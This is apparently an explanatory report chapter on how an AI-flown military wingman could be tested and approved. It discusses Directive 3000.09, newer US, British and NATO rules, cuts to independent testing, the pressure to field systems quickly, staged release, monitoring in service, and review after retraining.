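The people who write an assurance case can also weaken it. In 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. The Nimrod already had a safety case, which is an assurance case about safety. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that its writers had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and had missed the hazard that probably caused the fire. After 60 clean flights, the wingman's developers could easily make the same assumption.

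### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The main American rules are in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually known as Directive 3000.09. It requires testing for all the armed systems it covers, but doesn't require an assurance case. Some systems also need a review in which senior officials verify a list of conditions. Whether a system needs this review depends mainly on who selects its targets. Once activated, an autonomous weapon system can select and engage targets without further human intervention, whereas a semi-autonomous one engages only targets that an operator has selected.

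| Version of the wingman | Does the directive apply? | Senior review? |
|---|---|---|
| Unarmed | No | No |
| Armed, and the pilot selects every target | Yes, as a semi-autonomous system | No |
| Armed, and selects targets itself, but only to defend the crewed fighter against incoming missiles under a pilot's supervision | Yes, as an autonomous system | Probably not, because of an exemption for such defence |
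| Armed, and selects and attacks targets itself | Yes, as an autonomous system | Yes |

These categories reflect public concern about machines that choose whom to kill, but they suit the wingman poorly because its learned policy flies the aircraft. If the pilot selects the targets, the wingman could enter service without a senior official reviewing its distance claim under this directive, even though a collision could kill the pilot. Other approval rules still apply.

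The testing rules cover both kinds of armed system. The Pentagon must test them in realistic conditions, against opponents who adapt, and must look for unexpected behaviour that emerges from the system as a whole. For the wingman, that means using trained opponents to search deliberately for such behaviour, as well as flying random sorties. Any change made after the first operational tests must be suitably checked to make sure it hasn't weakened critical safety features.

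The directive calls for "sufficient confidence" but sets no maximum failure rate. It defines minimising failures as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still meeting the mission's objectives. A single limit for every weapon would make little sense, because a jammed sensor on a small drone and an attack on a friendly aircraft have very different consequences. Under the directive, the Pentagon's research and engineering chief oversees minimum thresholds. Without a threshold, the wingman's developers have to justify their figure of one in 10,000 themselves.

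Some of the rules suit ordinary software better than a learned policy. They call for extra tests whenever a change creates a new "operating state", and possibly a repeat of all the operational tests if it alters how the system moves between states. Engineers can list those states for conventional software, but retraining can change how the wingman flies in haze without adding or removing a state. Testers must also show that engineers can reprogram the system quickly to correct unintended behaviour. This is sensible in war, but the test record has to start again after each correction.

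Where a senior review is necessary, it happens twice, before formal development and before fielding. At the second review, two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff verify, among other things, that:

- the tests assessed reliability under realistic conditions, including possible enemy actions;
- a monitoring system is in place to notice changes in the environment, the input data and the way people use the weapon;
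- operators have training that explains the system's limits;
- lawyers have reviewed the weapon.

In cases of urgent military need, one of the reviewing officials can ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the review. Congress has since passed a provision on notification of these waivers, recorded in AGORA as *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*. The exemption for supervised defence deserves at least as much attention. It covers the defence of bases against sudden or massed attacks, and the Patriot batteries had a similar task in 2003, also with a person in charge.

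The directive requires AI to undergo rigorous testing but, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, doesn't cover specific testing protocols. It leaves those to other documents, such as Manual 5000.101, which the Pentagon issued in December 2024 on operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems.

### The overdue revision

The 2023 text may soon be replaced. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered a review every year after that. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* dates the memorandum to 5 June, which puts the deadline at 3 September. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a revision, but one may already exist, as its new targeting doctrine existed for about two months before becoming public.

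The memorandum gives some idea of what to expect. It calls for faster adoption of AI and the removal of unnecessary barriers, but also for systems that are reliable, robust and controllable. It defines reliability as performing as required, without failure, under given conditions. Unlike the definition that NIST quotes, this one leaves out the time interval, so a developer could choose one that makes the system look reliable. Its definition of robustness is stricter and includes performance outside the intended operating conditions, for which most developers will have little evidence. The White House also asked for standard methods of testing and verification within 120 days, although these may not become public either.

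People who want to change the directive disagree about how. CSIS argues that software which combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should count as a weapon system in its own right. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) argues for updating the existing definitions. Neither proposal would necessarily bring the wingman's flying under senior review. Michael Horowitz, a former official tasked with updating the directive in 2022, told NOTUS that the current version was written to adapt to new technology. He is not very worried about the revision, because he trusts the military to want reliable weapons.

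Congress may settle some of these questions first. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Arms Control Association, 2026) describes a Senate committee's draft defence bill that would write the review process and testing criteria into law and set up a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Recording near misses would be especially valuable for learned agents, since the record would include flights like the one on which a test pilot overrode a wrong turn and landed safely.

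### British and NATO rules

Britain's equivalent policy, JSP 936, dates from November 2024 and covers AI throughout defence, whether or not it controls a weapon. An unarmed wingman would fall under it, though not under Directive 3000.09. The policy makes a named senior officer in each defence organisation responsible for that organisation's use of AI. British practice also relies more on explicit argument, because the armed forces have long required safety cases for their equipment. Safety cases make it easier to see which assumptions a decision rests on, provided that someone challenges them, which hardly happened with the Nimrod.

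NATO has principles for AI but no process for approving it. In 2021 its members agreed that AI should have well-defined uses and be tested and assured within those uses throughout its life. The wording is nearly the same as the Pentagon's principle on reliability. Each member still decides whether a weapon may enter its service, so two allies could read the wingman's case and reach opposite decisions. A British pilot might then have to fly beside an American wingman that Britain would not have approved.

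### Who judges the evidence

The wingman's developers know the policy best, but they gain the most from its approval. The programme office, which buys the aircraft for the government, can demand more tests, but it is responsible for the schedule that those tests would delay. Independent operational testers fly a system in realistic conditions and are supposed to have no stake in the result.

The Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, heads this independent testing. Under Department of Defense rules, the director's office approves operational test plans for major programmes and evaluates whether the tests give enough confidence. It also sets standards for collecting data after a weapon enters service. Commanders must then use the weapon in ways consistent with its testing and approval. Of these people, only commanders know the weather and enemy the weapon will face, but they can't repeat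 the tests, so they depend on the others to have stated the operating conditions honestly.

In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the testing office to cut its staff by about half, to 46 people, and to end its contractor support. The 2027 budget request would cut its funding by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association. The Senate draft would make the office responsible for ensuring that autonomous weapons work against adaptive enemies. A learned agent needs new checks after every retraining, so the demand for testers is rising as their number falls, though the cuts don't prove that the remaining staff will do worse work.

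Testing may also move closer to the organisations that field the weapons. In September 2026, Hegseth began Project Agincourt, an effort to create an Autonomous Warfare Command. According to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*, one existing task force will handle operational testing, training and deployment. The Senate draft would give a similar command its own authority over operational tests. Testers who work beside operators see faults early and understand how people really use the aircraft, and the military services already run their own operational tests. However, a command whose success depends on the number of drones it fields has a reason to accept weak evidence, so it matters more that someone outside the command can read the raw results.

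### The dispute over speed

When Hegseth announced Autowarcom, he said that "the pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it," according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*. The article cites an estimate that drones cause about 70% of Russian casualties in Ukraine. On this view, two more years of testing also harms the crews who fly without the help the new system could have given them.

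The new targeting doctrine, approved in April 2026, makes a similar argument. According to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, it envisages a shift from people starting actions to AI starting them while people monitor. The doctrine suggests that the speed of future wars "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". It also warns against relying too heavily on AI output without human oversight and calls for clear ethical guidelines, but does not supply them. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions. Both statements can be true, because the official described current practice and the doctrine describes a possible future. Neither indicates how much evidence the Pentagon will want before it moves from current practice to that future.

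Critics fear that the Pentagon will decide whether to field an agent based on schedules. Senator Ruben Gallego told NOTUS that he didn't want the Pentagon to move so fast that it set policy without thinking through the consequences. Anthropic, an AI company that supplies the Pentagon, fell out with it partly because the company considered its own technology not yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. That judgement concerns language models, so it can't be used to determine whether a flight policy is ready. But the warning carries some weight because the company had a commercial reason to say the opposite.

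Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that an internal memo requires the Autonomous Warfare Command to reach an initial capability by 1 October 2027. American planners reportedly also aim for 500 autonomous aircraft by 2032. Neither target depends on what the tests find. A deadline need not lead to a bad decision, but it makes an inconvenient result harder to report.

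The argument for speed is strong when an agent would prevent more losses than it causes. Suppose that, in a war, the enemy shoots down an unaccompanied fighter on one sortie in 500, and a fighter with a wingman on one in 1,000. The wingman then saves one fighter in every 1,000 sorties, so it is worth having if it destroys a fighter by collision less often than that. About 3,000 sorties without a collision would support this at 95% confidence. In peacetime there are no enemy attacks for the wingman to prevent, and the same collision risk would be unacceptable. The same evidence could therefore justify approving the wingman in a war but not in peacetime. But the calculation also depends on the claim that a wingman halves losses to the enemy, and anyone who argues for speed needs evidence for that too.

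The claim that early fielding produces the missing evidence is partly right. If 500 aircraft each flew ten sorties a month, they would complete 30,000 real sorties with real sensors in six months, far sooner than a test fleet could. But these sorties count towards one failure rate only if every aircraft flies the same version, and peacetime patrols provide no evidence about an enemy's tactics. If the policy broke its distance rule once in every 500 sorties, the full fleet would commit about ten breaches in the first month. Someone also has to collect and judge the data, so cutting the testing office weakens the best argument for fielding early.

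### Choices between yes and no

The approving authority can reduce the risk by approving less than the developers asked for. Narrowing the operating conditions is often the quickest way to do this, especially if it removes the weakest assumption. The case for approving the wingman depends on it detecting every aircraft nearby, so the authority could approve it only for airspace in which every aircraft broadcasts its position, and forbid flight when the wingman's receiver fails. This would be enough for training and for ferrying aircraft between bases, but not for combat, because enemy aircraft don't broadcast their positions.

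If the pilot has to approve each target, a bad decision by the policy can't start an attack by itself, and the wingman becomes a semi-autonomous system under the directive. Approval doesn't prevent collisions, and it offers little protection if the pilot has as little time and information as the Patriot crew had.

Staged release lets the number of flights grow with the evidence. After n real sorties without a breach, the failure rate could still be as high as 3/n, so the next m sorties could contain an average of up to

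3m / n

breaches. If each stage doubles the total number of sorties, m equals n, and the average is at most three. If one breach in 30 ends in a collision, the stage has at most about a 10% chance of one. Starting from the 60 test flights, nine such stages bring the total to about 30,700 sorties. The developers should decide in advance what stops the release, for example a single breach, because it is much harder to ground 100 aircraft after squadrons have come to depend on them.

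A recent memo on counter-drone weapons similarly tells commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of use, and allows interim or time-limited approvals when tests indicate a low or manageable risk, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. Vincent (2026) reports in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* that the Pentagon issued a corrected copy in November. A time limit is also a useful safeguard for a learned agent because it prompts officials to review new evidence when the approval expires, but it loses its value if they renew the approval automatically.

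Monitoring in service works best with events that are more common than breaches. Suppose the wingman normally passes within 250 metres of another aircraft on one sortie in 100. In 1,000 sorties, the squadron should expect about ten such passes, and 20 or more would happen by chance less than 1% of the time. If the rate of breaches doubled from one in 10,000 sorties to one in 5,000, there would still be an 82% chance of seeing none in 1,000 sorties. A rise in close passes can therefore give an early warning that the weather, the enemy or the crews' habits have changed, though a fault that leads straight to a collision may not cause such a rise first.

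Everyone involved should agree beforehand on when retraining requires a new review. The directive requires a new senior review if the algorithm, mission or environment changes so much that the original approval no longer covers it. It doesn't settle whether new weights in the same network count as a changed algorithm. The counter-drone memo bars the services from repeating a safety review of the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk. That rule would be circular for a learned policy, because the developers can't know whether retraining has created a new risk until they test for it.

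For the wingman, the authority could treat every retrained policy as a material change but match the work to what has changed. The developers would repeat the simulated sorties, the search and the proofs for each version, then fly a short set of live tests before release. They could keep the sensor results, and the filter's proof too if the aircraft and autopilot were the same. A new mission, a new kind of airspace or permission to select targets would go back to the approving authority. In an emergency, a squadron could return to the last approved version while the developers tested the new one, provided the fault they were correcting was less dangerous than going without the aircraft.
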